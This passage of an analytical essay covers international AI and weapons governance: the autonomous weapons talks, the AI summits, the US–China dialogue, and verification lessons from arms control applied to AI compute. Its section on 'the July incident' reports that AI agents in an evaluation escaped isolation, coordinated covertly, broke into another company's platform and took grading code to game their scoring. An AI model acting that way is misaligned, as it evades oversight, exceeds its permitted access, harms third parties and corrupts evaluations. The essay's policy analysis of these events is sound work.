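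A strict new limit on an entrenched technology would be one kind of evidence against the theory. The CFC phase-out is one such case, and Lithuania is another. Lithuania got more than 70% of its electricity from two Soviet reactors at Ignalina, of the same basic type as those at Chernobyl, and few countries have been more dependent on a single plant. The European Union made closing the reactors a condition of membership and helped to pay for it. Lithuania wanted to join more than it wanted to keep the reactors, so despite strong lock-in it closed one in 2004 and the other in 2009.

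Early, binding and substantive agreements would be evidence against the other half of the theory. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon, less than ten years after the first satellite and two years before anyone landed there. At the time, only two countries had much capacity in space, and nobody knew what space would be worth. By Rabitz's reasoning, those conditions should have led to a vague declaration rather than a binding treaty with specific bans.

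Uncertainty may even have helped, since two sides that don't know who will reach the Moon first may both prefer a rule that nobody can own it. Similarly, teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model are most careful when they know nothing about who is ahead. But the treaty was less demanding than it looks. The Soviet Union was testing a missile that would travel through part of an orbit before coming down, and American officials accepted that the ban did not cover it.

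Early rules are not always soft, even in Rabitz's own history of nuclear power. European governments signed a binding treaty on liability for nuclear accidents in 1960, when the industry was only a few years old, though the industry had reason to like it because it capped what operators would have to pay.

The theory is therefore best read as a description of what usually happens. In the exceptions, agreement was usually easier because there were good substitutes, compensation was generous or neither side badly wanted the weapon. Rabitz allows for such exceptions, and points out that governments can sometimes trade concessions on unrelated subjects, as Lithuania and the EU did. But a theory that allows so many exceptions is hard to refute with one case. A fairer test would start with technologies chosen without regard to how their regulation turned out, then record when each rule appeared,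 whether it was binding and how much it changed.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs.

In 1995 members of the same convention banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used them widely, though American and Chinese firms had already developed portable models. Armies gave up little because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomous drones are much more useful to armies than blinding lasers, particularly when an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot.

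The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on one. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the members decide by consensus, so a single country can block any text.

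After talks that ran into the early hours, countries agreed to "launch the elaboration" of an international instrument on "killer robots" over the next two years. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (New Indian Express, 2026) quotes the conference president, Julien Thoni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". Thoni expects the work to separate weapons that humanitarian law already forbids from those that states could regulate.

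The agreement sets no binding limits on anyone's weapons and does not guarantee that the final text will. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement significant but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty.

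Unequal capacity explains the result quite well, since the countries with the most advanced weapons resisted most. Uncertainty explains less of it, because after more than a decade of talks the reluctant governments probably have a good idea of what they would lose under a ban. Another report on the technology is therefore unlikely to change their minds.

The other countries could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention. They did this with anti-personnel landmines, which armies had used for decades. After talks under the convention produced only modest limits, supporters of a full ban agreed on one in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 five European neighbours of Russia gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they wanted mines for defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military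 powers could face similar problems.

### AI from Bletchley to Geneva

Governments began holding regular summits on AI safety in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, the hosts focused more on investment and access, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Another summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. The summits gave governments a common vocabulary but did not produce any binding rules.

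In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies that cover only non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting for all member states.

The panel wrote its first report in three months and presented it when the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls for safety, wider access to AI and a move from abstract ethics to practical measures. Nothing the participants agreed to there is binding on states.

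If uncertainty is one of the main obstacles to agreement, a trusted panel should help reduce it. But the panel can do little about unequal capacity, and better evidence might divide governments further if some of them learn how much they stand to gain. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026, which suggests that it objected to the UN's role rather than that it lacked facts.

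### The July incident

In the same month, AI agents did serious damage outside OpenAI's control during a test of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but METR, the non-profit evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

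OpenAI later said that on 19 July five agents had used other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed settings for the evaluation and obtained private grading code. Fortune reported in September that agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

The incident settled a dispute over whether agents could get past a leading developer's controls and break into another company without anyone telling them to. Governments responded differently. Finland and Norway referred in their September appeal to systems that had got around testing safeguards. In the same week, President Trump told the UN that American law enforcement could deal with any problem. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

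Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments had adopted two binding conventions. By early December 2026, nearly five months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, governments had adopted no binding international rule in response. Chernobyl was a far larger accident, and its fallout contaminated farmland. Governments also had no agreed guidelines on AI accidents that they could quickly turn into a treaty.

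### The United States and China

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, have made more progress with each other than their public positions suggest. They held their first official AI dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, Xi Jinping came to Washington for a summit. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

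Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chernobyl notification convention is much more precise. It defines the kind of accident that triggers the duty and lists what a government must report, including the time, place and likely cause. It is hard to say whether the July attack would have qualified under the AI agreement, since both the developer and the victim were U.S. companies.

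The direct line between the US and China was still unfinished in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports a speech in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue now existed and the two countries "are establishing" the line.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they disagreed in public, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi calling for AI to remain under human control. But the next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

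Bessent's wording leaves the scope of this promise uncertain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" operations. A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the broader version of the promise but perhaps not the narrower one. Even so, the promise goes further than the two countries' 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

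The AsiaOne report does not mention a separate November meeting of officials under the dialogue, so it is unclear from the report whether that meeting took place or what came of it. The result that Bessent announced came from the leaders.

While the two presidents were agreeing in Shenzhen to keep humans involved, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a commitment to binding rules on much the same subject. The United States apparently prefers a political promise to China, which it can interpret for itself, to a treaty with 127 other members. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

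China says it wants both the dialogue with the U.S. and a larger role for the UN. In September a foreign ministry spokesperson called the UN the main channel for global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

| Date | Step | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | No |
| May 2024 | Companies' commitments in Seoul | No |
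| September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention opens for signature | Yes for its members, once it takes effect |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | No |
| August 2025 | UN resolution on the panel and the Dialogue | It creates the two bodies but sets no limits on AI |
| July 2026 | First Global Dialogue | No |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | No, a political agreement |
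| November 2026 | US–China promise on military decisions | No, a political promise |
| November 2026 | Decision on autonomous weapons in Geneva | It starts two years of work and sets no limits on weapons |

### Is AI still at the early stage?

Three years of diplomacy have produced many declarations and one binding convention, which is not yet in force. Rabitz, who mentions AI only briefly, expects this kind of result when a technology's effects are uncertain and a few countries lead its development.

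AI may be harder to govern than the theory implies. Rabitz assumes that uncertainty falls as a technology matures, which was roughly true of reactors, because a plant built in 1975 behaves much the same ten years later. But developers replace AI models within months, and each new model can do things its predecessor could not. Governments could therefore remain unsure about the risks while hospitals, banks and armies become locked into using the technology.

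If more countries develop frontier models, their interests may become more alike, as Rabitz expects, but more governments will have to agree before a limit covers most of the danger.

Early AI rules already show signs of hardening in the way he describes. California and the EU have turned parts of AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties. This makes the companies' promises harder to drop, but California's law still relies heavily on each company's own account of which risks matter. If a later treaty copies this approach, it will have the same weakness.

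### Waiting for a disaster

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing have become too serious to ignore. The nuclear conventions and the response to the *Titanic* disaster support this. The ship sank in April 1912 with too few lifeboats, and by January 1914 governments had signed a treaty that required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a constant radio watch on large ships.

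However, a crisis is not enough to ensure that governments cooperate. Covid-19 killed millions of people from 2020, but members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States. They left the most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later talks. During the pandemic, many governments banned mask exports and competed for vaccines. After an AI disaster, governments could likewise blame each other instead of cooperating, particularly if nobody could tell whose system had caused it.

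Rules that governments write in a crisis are also often poor. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act quickly after the Enron accounting scandal. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had filled the act with ideas that campaigners had promoted for years and that research did not support. The sinking of the *Titanic* led to stricter American rules on lifeboats. In July 1915, before those rules took effect, the owners of the *Eastland*, an already unstable passenger ship on the Great Lakes, added lifeboats and rafts. Three weeks later the ship rolled over at its dock in Chicago, partly because of the extra weight, and 844 people died.

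Legislators in a hurry use whatever proposals are at hand, so the quality of crisis rules depends on work done beforehand. The IAEA's guidelines on reporting accidents had little visible effect in 1985, but a year later they gave negotiators something tested to work from. Governments could now draft a similar text on AI incidents that says which events to report, to whom and how quickly. They could also give any emergency rule an expiry date, as Romano recommended for financial laws, so that a bad rule would not last simply because nobody repealed it.

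Relying on a crisis is still risky, because the first disaster has to be large enough to frighten governments but small enough to recover from. The July incident seems to have been too small to frighten them. With an engineered pathogen or a system that nobody can switch off, the first disaster that frightens governments might also be impossible to recover from.

### Signs of early agreement

The autonomous weapons talks provide a test of Rabitz's theory. The theory will have failed on a hard case if members of the convention agree by 2028 on a binding limit that stops the United States, Russia or China from fielding a weapon it was already developing. A ban on weapons that nobody wants would be much weaker evidence against it, as would a strict treaty that the main military powers refused to join.

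The US–China channel could produce evidence sooner, for example if the two governments published a list of incidents that each must report. It would be stronger evidence if one of them used the channel to report an embarrassing accident that the other had not discovered, since a government gains little in the short run from doing so. If the channel went unused, outsiders could not tell whether there had been no incidents or whether incidents had gone unreported.

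The most convincing result would be a limit on frontier AI that went beyond what companies already do, such as a duty to halt a training run when outside tests showed a specified danger. It would have to bind both countries while each still thought it could win. Neither government is likely to accept such a duty unless it can verify that the other has stopped.

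## Can promises be checked and enforced?

Verification means that others check whether a party does what it has promised. Without it, two governments that both mean to keep an agreement may still break it, because each knows that the other would gain by cheating in secret and neither can prove that it isn't cheating. The promise that Trump and Xi made in November about human involvement in military decisions has this weakness. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the promise will work. A foreign observer who sees a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer or a computer chose the target.

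Distrust of a rival country also weakens rules at home. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes American and Chinese lawmakers retreating from ambitious AI rules because each side fears falling behind the other. Reliable checks would make that fear harder to use as an argument against such rules.

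### What makes checking easy or hard

Large, rare and immobile things are the easiest to check. A satellite can photograph a missile silo but not a flask of bacteria. Equipment with civilian uses causes a different problem, because finding it doesn't prove that anyone has broken a promise. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, so an inspector has to learn what people are doing with them.

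Inspection can also expose secrets. Counting a country's bombs does not make them less powerful, but a government that reveals a software flaw it plans to exploit lets its rival fix the flaw. Countries may therefore refuse inspections even when they have nothing illegal to hide.

Inspectors also need to find violations early enough for the other side to respond. If a secret project takes a year to produce a decisive weapon and inspectors need 14 months to find it, they will be too late. Finding it in three months would leave the other side nine months to act.

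### Counting nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars all members from having nuclear weapons, except the five that had tested one before 1967. The members it bars must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material.

The inspectors work much like auditors. A government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has at each site and reports what arrives and leaves. Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should then hold 520 kg, so if inspectors measure 510 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Seals and cameras help inspectors tell whether anyone moved material between visits. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material needs little further processing.

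Accounting for plutonium is less reliable at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the books could be wrong by 80 kg even if nobody has stolen any. So inspectors at such plants depend more on cameras and frequent stock-takes.

Accounting also cannot reveal a site that a government has not declared. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing missing. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a secret weapons programme with thousands of staff. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium with electromagnets and centrifuges, and had done some of the work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it had also begun a crash effort to make a bomb from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking.

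The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 countries have brought into force. Governments that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge factories and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium. In 2003 such samples revealed undeclared highly enriched uranium in Iran.

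North Korea shows that detecting a violation is not enough to stop it. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. The agency's laboratory analysis pointed to several operations over a few years, so North Korea had probably separated more. It refused access to two suspected waste sites. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended that decision during talks with the United States. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, withdrew the next month and tested a bomb in 2006. The NPT allows any member to leave with three months' notice if it believes that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

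Inspectors know much less about Iran's nuclear programme than they once did. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted extra inspections. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft later bombed three nuclear sites. The bombing damaged the plants but left inspectors less certain where the uranium was. Iran then restricted inspections, and in November 2025 the agency said that it could no longer verify the stockpile. In September 2026, Trump and Xi both called on Iran to honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to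 Wu (2026), *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

These failures are easier to see than decisions not to build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty may not be the reason, since many members never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally's. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, a 2016 study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, provides stronger evidence than a count of members without bombs. After adjusting for the kinds of countries that tend to join, they estimated that NPT membership made countries less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

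### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members, which formerly included the Soviet Union, can veto action there.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but foreign scientists could not investigate the site. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. American and Russian scientists then mapped the victims' locations on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

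Western governments learned how large the Soviet programme was mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect.

Members later spent more than six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a government determined to cheat and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Both objections have some merit, because a weapons laboratory can be small and look much like an ordinary one. But without inspections, an honest government has no good way to clear itself of suspicion.

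### Destroying chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched eight countries destroy all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of its stockpile in July 2023.

The OPCW also inspects civilian chemical plants. Companies may cover sensitive equipment if they can satisfy the inspectors in another way, which partly protects trade secrets. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. No member has ever done so, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

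Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships and plants helped to destroy. But it had not declared everything, and its forces went on using chemical weapons. Investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and a chlorine attack that killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

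Russia, Syria's ally, used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end the joint inquiry that had assigned blame for the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. OPCW members then voted by majority to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been part of the chemical weapons programme.

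| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facilities** | Few and mostly large | Many, and some very small | Large stockpiles, but thousands of civilian plants |
| **Civilian uses** | Power and research | Medicine and food | Most of the chemical industry |
| **Secrets at risk** | Plant designs | Drug research and biodefence | Industrial processes |
| **Routine inspections** | Yes | No | Yes |
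| **Major violation** | Iraq's secret programme | The Soviet programme | Syria's hidden weapons |
| **How outsiders confirmed it** | Inspections after a war | Defectors and a later admission | Investigations after attacks |

In each of these cases, the main danger was a site or stockpile the government had not declared. Inspections of declared sites still help, because they force a government that wants to cheat to build a separate secret supply chain, which is slower and more expensive.

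### What outsiders can verify about AI

Frontier AI combines features of all three technologies. Large training runs need buildings that are as conspicuous as nuclear plants. The chips used for training are also used for chatbots and drug discovery, so they have even more civilian uses than chemical equipment. A careless inspection could expose a model's weights, which a rival could copy in full.

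The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by independent scientists, separates what outsiders can check from what they cannot:

- **Possible now or soon.** Outsiders could check how much computing power a developer has, where it is, how much goes to training, where training data came from and whether the developer followed its safety-testing procedures.
- **Not yet possible.** Nobody can reliably verify the inner workings of a frontier model, because even its developers do not understand them well enough.

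An agreement that limits the size of training runs is much easier to check than one that bans models disposed to cause harm. It is also cruder, since a model's size does not reliably show whether it is dangerous.

The board favours checks on computing power because frontier AI needs a lot of it, and because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The scientists disagreed about whether hardware could provide checks that rival states would trust. Their estimates of what this would take ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

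Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what known data centres do and making sure that no others exist. They propose six sources of evidence that could each reveal a violation even if the others failed: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and ordinary spying. Whistleblowers and spies can be used today, but most of the hardware still needs years of work.

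### Watching a known data centre

An inspector standing beside a server cannot see what it is computing. One solution is to record what the data centre does and repeat a sample of the work later. If the operator says a certain model gave a certain answer, the inspector can run the same model on the same question and compare the results.

Rounding differences once made it unreliable to check an AI computation by rerunning it. Chips do huge numbers of approximate calculations in parallel, so two runs may differ slightly, and a cheat could hide messages or extra work in those differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that an inspector who knows certain details of the original set-up can reproduce the results to the last bit with modern software for running models, so a mismatch can no longer be blamed on rounding.

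Checking a computation by repeating it takes a lot of computing power, so some researchers use mathematical proofs instead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that reduces the time needed for a proof from minutes to milliseconds. But the method covers only the use of a finished model, while many proposed treaties would limit training.

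A design by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would cover everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. A device on every outside cable computes a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, but from which nobody can practically reconstruct the data.
2. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
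3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The operator must produce the matching data in a secure facility, where computers repeat the work without showing the data to the inspector.

If an operator lied about one record in 1,000, a random check of 3,200 records would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of catching at least one lie. The device also rewrites spare fields in the traffic and changes the traffic's timing, so that the operator cannot use either to send hidden messages. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, because simple optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the inspector receives.

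Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre through the cables. It would not directly stop the work itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

Engineers have begun to test some of these ideas. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes a pilot that records and repeats the work of one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its monitors and publish the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in the technology's success, so the published failures are especially useful.

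Other methods are further from being ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A tamper-resistant meter that counts a chip's calculations might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough data centres, a total of five and a half to eight years. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody is trying to fool it. But if a monitor wrongly flagged 5% of 1,000 permitted computing jobs, rival governments would have 50 false alarms to argue about.

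The July statement by AI company employees similarly warned, according to Fortune, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier development deliberately. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause agreed today would probably mean switching data centres off, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Inspectors can verify a shutdown quite easily, because idle chips use little power and give off little heat. But a shutdown would also cut off the hospitals and businesses that use the same chips, so few governments would agree to one before a serious emergency. Better verification tools would let permitted work continue during a pause.

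### Finding a hidden one

The larger problem is finding hidden sites, as it was for inspectors in Iraq. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for checking AI agreements and find that most attention has gone to known data centres. They expect the search for hidden ones to fail first.

People can identify large data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that stand out on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four of the smaller ones.

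Sales records can help investigators trace AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A government could in principle have collected some of those before an agreement began.

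How much this matters depends on the limit that governments choose. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a secret run at the limit would take about this long:

| Hidden chips | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
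| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Governments could probably check a limit of 10²⁷ computing operations. Anyone breaking it would have to hide about 100,000 chips for most of a year, and Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult but not impossible to hide. A limit of 10²⁴ would be very hard to check, because someone could break it within a month at a site that looks like a supermarket.

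Governments would have to lower the limit over time to keep covering the same dangers, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Tracking new chips from the factory would help, because a hidden site could then use only chips diverted before tracking began. Governments therefore have a reason to start counting chips before there is any agreement to limit their use. Intelligence agencies may also find smaller sites than public researchers can. The figure of 10,000 chips comes from a single public analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement.

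Promises about military devices are even harder to check. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI systems such as weapons. An army would have to let a rival examine the software in its drones, and could change that software after the inspectors left.

### Which arrangement has worked for weapons?

Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare ways to govern technologies with military uses. They sort them by who enforces the rules (professional groups, states or an international body) and by the stage at which the rules apply (development, spread or use). They think professional norms and national standards help with civilian AI but would not stop governments from racing for military advantage. That leaves four possibilities:

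| Arrangement | How it would work | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with norms of use | A few powers keep the technology, agree how to use it and deny it to others, who receive some of its benefits | The NPT | The few can keep racing |
| Verifiable limits | The leading powers accept limits and let others check them | No clear case for a powerful weapon without a substitute | Checks may be too intrusive or miss violations |
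| International monopoly | One international body controls the most advanced work | A failed American plan of 1946 for atomic energy | It concentrates power |
| Dominance by one country | One country gets so far ahead that others cannot compete | The brief American nuclear monopoly after 1945 | Everyone depends on the winner's restraint |

Non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only approach with a strong precedent as a multilateral agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is easier to achieve because it protects the leading powers' position and needs less intrusive checks. Monitoring goods that cross borders exposes fewer secrets than monitoring a rival's activities at home, and one more small nuclear power would change the balance of power less than a superpower's secret breakthrough.

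Sceptics of verifiable limits argue that the apparent precedents have other explanations. Governments banned biological weapons without inspections partly because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited systems that did not yet work well, and the United States left it once those systems looked more promising.

This may understate what rivals will accept. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They eliminated 2,692 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors monitor a missile factory around the clock for 13 years. Emery-Xu and colleagues could point out that both countries had other missiles that could hit the same targets, but that explains why they gave up the missiles better than why they let in the inspectors.

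For AI, a non-proliferation agreement would address the risks from terrorists and small states but not the race between the United States and China. It would be enough if advanced AI became safer as developers learned more, since the leading countries would then have less reason to take risks. But if each new model is both more powerful and more dangerous, the agreement's own members could still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which arrangement is most feasible.

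### When a great power breaks the rules

The IAEA and the OPCW can report a violation, but other governments have to act on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute much of the NPT's success to the great powers, which protected allies that gave up nuclear weapons and threatened countries that sought them. Nobody can put similar pressure on the United States or China, which can veto Security Council measures and are too large for most countries to punish through trade.

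When punishment is weaker, detection has to be more reliable to deter cheating. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a country and undetected cheating is worth 40. If getting caught would leave it with a net loss of 60, it gains by cheating only when the chance of detection is below 30%. If the country is so powerful that its net loss would be only 5, it gains by cheating as long as the chance is below about 67%. Inspections that would deter a small state may therefore fail to deter a superpower.

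When one country breaks a treaty, the usual remedy is for the other side to stop complying too. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it, and after five years of argument the United States left the treaty. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty no longer limited either country.

For AI, the threat to resume development works only if the honest country can catch up. That country should keep its chips and staff ready, although this makes it easier for it to cheat. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention an alternative in which large training runs would need digital keys from several countries. Each country could then block a run without having to punish anyone afterwards. They also suggest placing an international AI facility where any major power could destroy it. The threat to destroy it would be credible,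 but a false alarm could start a war.

Publicizing violations is less dangerous, and it helped against the illegal production of CFC-11 in China. But Hoffman and colleagues found that transparency alone had no detectable benefit across the treaties they studied, and a great power is more likely to deny a violation when its security is at stake. Even then, a good monitoring system would give other governments time to protect themselves.

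### Tests an AI agreement would have to pass

The most useful technical test would be a contest in which one team of engineers runs a secret training job in a monitored data centre, a second team tries to detect it, and both publish the results. If the second team repeatedly caught the job before it finished, without many false alarms, checks on known data centres would be practical. The monitoring would have to work across tens of thousands of chips, because success on one rack proves little about a whole site.

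Governments could test the search for hidden sites in the same way. One country could secretly set up 5,000 chips in an ordinary building and ask its allies to find them. If the allies failed even with spies and electricity records, a treaty with a low limit would be unsafe. A full count of the missing million chips would be just as useful, because it would show how large a secret site could be.

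The United States and China could test their political willingness to accept monitoring by letting each other's equipment into a single data centre, beginning with an old model that contains no valuable secrets. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which helped the two governments agree on how to check a treaty they had signed 14 years earlier but had not yet ratified. A similar AI experiment would not prove that either country would accept a limit, but if both refused the experiment, better monitoring technology would make little difference.

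## Who writes the rules and who gains?

Even if the United States and China could perfectly check whether each kept its promises, other countries might object to those promises. Suppose the two agree that nobody may train a model larger than today's largest. Both would keep the models they have, while a country without a frontier model would lose the chance to build one and would go on buying from companies in the two countries that wrote the rule.

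A limit on a technology can protect everyone and still preserve the lead of those who already have it, even if the people who wrote the limit sincerely want safety. Governments in poorer countries have made this objection to technology rules for decades. When Pakistan told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny technology, it repeated a complaint that many countries had made about nuclear energy.

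### What fairness between states could mean

People who call an agreement fair may have quite different things in mind:

- **Equal voice.** Every state has the same vote. Barbados then counts for as much as India, which has about 5,000 times as many people.
- **Equal burdens.** Every state makes the same cut or follows the same rule.
- **Burdens by capacity.** Richer states do more, start earlier or pay for others.
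- **Shared benefits.** States that accept a limit or supply something useful get part of what the technology produces.

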